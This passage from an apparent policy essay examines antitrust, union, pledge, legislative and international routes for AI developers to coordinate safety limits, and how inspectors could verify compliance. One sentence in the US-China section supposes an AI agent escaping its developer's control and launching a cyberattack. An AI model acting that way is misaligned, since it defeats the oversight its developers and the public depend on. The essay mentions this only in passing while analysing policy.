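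Developers probably don't need an antitrust waiver just to discuss dangers. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC announced that companies could normally share technical information about cyberattacks. A warning about a flaw in a model's safeguards is similar, but a discussion of launch dates or how fast to train the next model is much riskier.

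The two agencies are also replacing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* describes the inquiry they opened in February 2026. The old guidelines included a "safety zone" for collaborations with no more than 20% of the market. The leading AI developers' combined share would probably exceed that, so they would need guidance written with AI safety in mind.

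Until then, a developer could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives the department's view of a specific plan. Such a letter would work well for a plan to test models jointly. However, neither a letter nor new guidelines would prevent subscribers or a state from suing.

Congress could give stronger protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees that courts will judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss, which would be $120 million in the example above. It does not protect agreements to restrict output. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests extending the act to pauses that respond to specific dangers, have a time limit and are open to review. A 2025 draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would exempt companies that exchange "information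 or assistance" about the risks of frontier models. That wording covers a shared warning much more clearly than an agreement to stop training.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that reduce competition. Another suggested a standard-setting organisation, which could be a practical way to introduce a minimum testing time. The organisation could define adequate testing and let each company choose its own launch date.

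A shared standard should let companies do more than the minimum. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI developers that agreed to test for 20 days and no longer could face a similar complaint.

### Two cases about opening hours

An agreement between rival developers to limit working hours may carry legal risk, since US authorities have challenged rivals for limiting their opening hours. Car dealers in Detroit agreed to close their showrooms on Saturdays and three weekday evenings. The FTC objected that this reduced competition, and in 1989 ordered them to stop fixing their hours together and, for one year, to stay open for a minimum number of hours each week.

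The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld part of this decision in *In Re Detroit Auto Dealers Association, Inc* (1992). It agreed that limiting showroom hours could unreasonably restrain trade, but sent the case back to the FTC to decide whether an exemption for labour agreements protected any of the dealers. The dealers had acted partly because their sales staff wanted shorter hours and because of attempts to form unions. The FTC rejected this defence because the dealers had been "unwilling to bargain with their employees over hours of operation".

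The Supreme Court had reached a different result in *Local Union No. 189 v. Jewel Tea* (1965). Butchers' unions in Chicago had bargained for a rule that shops would sell meat only between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Jewel, a supermarket chain that wanted to sell meat in the evening, argued that the rule broke antitrust law. The Court ruled for the unions, though no single opinion had a majority. Justice Byron White's opinion relied on the rule's close connection to the butchers' own hours and on the fact that the unions had sought it for their members, not to help one group of shops against another.

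Together, the cases suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic would take a legal risk by agreeing with each other to cap researchers' hours, even if the researchers wanted a cap. A union that won the same cap from each of them in genuine bargaining would be much better protected.

Capping researchers' hours differs from closing car showrooms because customers can still use a chatbot while its developers sleep. A cap affects customers only indirectly, by delaying better models, and may hardly do that if very long hours add little output. But developers also compete to hire staff, so a court might object to employers jointly setting working conditions.

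*Jewel Tea* may also matter for AI agents. Jewel said that customers could serve themselves in the evening without a butcher. White accepted a finding that evening self-service would still affect the butchers' work, but wrote that the company would have had a strong case if it did not. A union trying to stop agents from running experiments overnight might therefore have to show that the agents created extra work for its members. It could do so if researchers had to answer alerts at night or faced a pile of results in the morning.

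A developer can cap its own working hours without an agreement with its rivals. It could publish the cap and how output changed afterward, and each rival could decide separately whether to adopt the same cap.

### Could unions win the limits?

American employees can ask for a union election once 30% of the workers the union would represent support holding one. If the union wins a majority of the votes cast, the employer must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, although it does not have to accept the union's demands. Supervisors and managers do not have these rights, which would exclude some senior researchers.

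Unions are a better route to limits on hours and workload than to a pause in AI development. A union could reasonably ask for an hours cap, rest after a sprint or enough staff to share night duty. Developers could more easily refuse to bargain over whether to train or release a model, because US law leaves many basic business decisions to management.

A union with members at several companies could seek the same cap from all of them. But in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a union can lose its protection from antitrust law if it agrees with some employers to impose terms on their competitors. A union that had won a cap at OpenAI could ask Anthropic for the same one, but promising OpenAI that it would do so could put that protection at risk.

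Organising researchers would be difficult because many own shares in their employer and would gain from a successful launch, and those who dislike their hours can often find another well-paid job. Existing efforts have had other aims. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were trying to unionise, mainly because of the company's defence work.

Researchers have unusual bargaining power while they remain hard to replace. If AI agents take over more of their work, a strike will slow a company down less, so a union would be in a stronger position if it formed soon.

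### A conditional pledge by researchers

Researchers could also act together without a union. Under a proposal from May 2026, they would promise to stop work on more capable models for a set number of months, but only if enough researchers at other developers made the same promise. The author suggested including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and starting with a survey of what terms researchers would accept.

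Once enough people had signed the pledge, they could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research. A website would show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies. Nobody would have to stop work alone, which addresses the fear that others will carry on.

The pledge's conditions would be hard to choose. Suppose each of the seven companies has an 80% chance of reaching the required number of signatures, independently of the others. If all seven must reach it, the pledge has about a 21% chance of taking effect. If five are enough, the chance rises to 85%, but two companies may then continue with most of their researchers.

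The organisers would have to confirm that each person worked for a developer, but avoid creating a list that an employer could obtain. The author had found no way to do this without risk. People who walked out could also lose their jobs, and those on H-1B work visas would then normally have 60 days to find another sponsor. Chinese researchers might attract their government's attention.

The walkout might also achieve less than its supporters hope, because training runs and AI agents can continue without some of the staff. It could even harm safety if the people who monitor those agents joined it, so those people should stay at work.

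US law exempts much collective action by workers from antitrust rules. The exemption is clearest when employees dispute their own pay or conditions, and less certain when they want to slow an entire industry. If executives secretly organised an employee pledge, it would look much more like an agreement between companies.

The author could not lead the project, and no developer's staff are known to have put the pledge into effect. Even an incomplete list of signatures could be informative, because a researcher who signed this pledge would be making a real personal sacrifice. By contrast, many signers of the *Pacing the Frontier* petition asked the government for help without risking their jobs.

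### Rules made by governments

A law avoids the antitrust problem because companies that obey it are not conspiring. It also binds companies that would not volunteer. But a federal limit on AI development would have to pass Congress and would normally need the president's signature.

President Trump opposes slowing AI. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety as a pretext for a cartel. A federal pause therefore looks unlikely while Trump is in office, unless a serious incident changes his mind.

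On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these limits working hours or training, but a company could ask its auditor to tell directors if a safety team was too small.

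The Justice Department later cited the accord in guidance on how companies should prevent and detect AI misconduct. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the department also said it would not be a "general regulator" of AI. The guidance may encourage companies to improve their controls, but it does not specify how many testers they should employ.

Government limits could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules under an antitrust waiver. His company competes with that group, but the concern is reasonable. A rule requiring 25 testers at $400,000 a year each would cost a company $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, but 10% for one with $100 million.

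Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies or basing the requirement on how dangerous a model is. The form of a pause also matters, because a six-month stop for everyone preserves the leader's lead, while a stop at a set level of capability lets companies that are behind continue until they reach it. A capability limit is therefore better for smaller rivals, and the leaders have more reason to oppose it.

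### Agreement between countries

A limit that applies only to American companies could help foreign ones. Suppose a Chinese developer is four months behind an American one and both advance at the same speed. If the American company pauses for six months, the Chinese company will be two months ahead when the pause ends. The real gain might be smaller, because companies that are behind often learn from the leader's published models and would have less to copy during the pause.

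The United States and China took a small step towards cooperation in September 2026. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that they agreed to hold talks, and the United States also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents. The channel could help officials find out whether a cyberattack came from a government or from an AI agent that had escaped its developer's control, but it would not slow training in either country.

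Chinese officials also have reason to distrust American proposals. In his essay, Amodei called for slower development but also for a wider American lead over China. China Daily, a state newspaper, compared his plan to a club that had written its rules before announcing the guest list. China would probably want a say in setting any limits, and would have little reason to accept one that kept its companies in second place.

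Even if the two countries agreed, developers elsewhere could try to catch up. Controls on advanced chips would make this harder, except in a country that already had enough chips.

### Checking that rivals comply

Each kind of limit would leave different evidence for inspectors.

| Limit | Evidence an inspector could check | Main way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Working hours | Computer logins, building records and confidential interviews | Work that nobody records |
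| Staffing | Payroll, qualifications and examples of work | Giving other employees safety titles |
| Testing time | Access dates, test logs and the release date | Starting with an unfinished model |
| Training | Lists of chips, electricity use and computer records | Hidden data centres, or disguising training as other work |

Testing time is easier to verify than staffing, because dates are harder to fake than job titles. People can easily hide extra hours, but a company that regularly breaks an hours cap gives inspectors many chances to catch it. If 10% of working weeks exceed the cap, an inspector who accurately checks 30 random weeks has a 96% chance of finding at least one violation. By contrast, if a single hidden training run is in one of 20 data centres, inspectors who visit five at random have only a 25% chance of choosing the right one.

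A training run on 100,000 processors would use 140 megawatts of electricity, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per processor, including cooling. An inspector could tell from the meter that the processors were running, but not what they were doing. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to recognise because the model spends much of the time generating answers, as it does for customers. Inspectors would probably need access to the developer's own computer records, which could reveal valuable training methods.

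The checks also need to be stricter where a company could gain more by cheating. A company would probably gain much less from secret overtime than from a secret training run, so rivals might accept occasional audits of working hours but demand continuous monitoring of training.

An independent auditor could do these checks and tell the other companies only whether a rival had complied, keeping launch dates, staff lists and training methods confidential. This would reduce the antitrust risk from sharing commercial information, though it would not make an illegal pause lawful.
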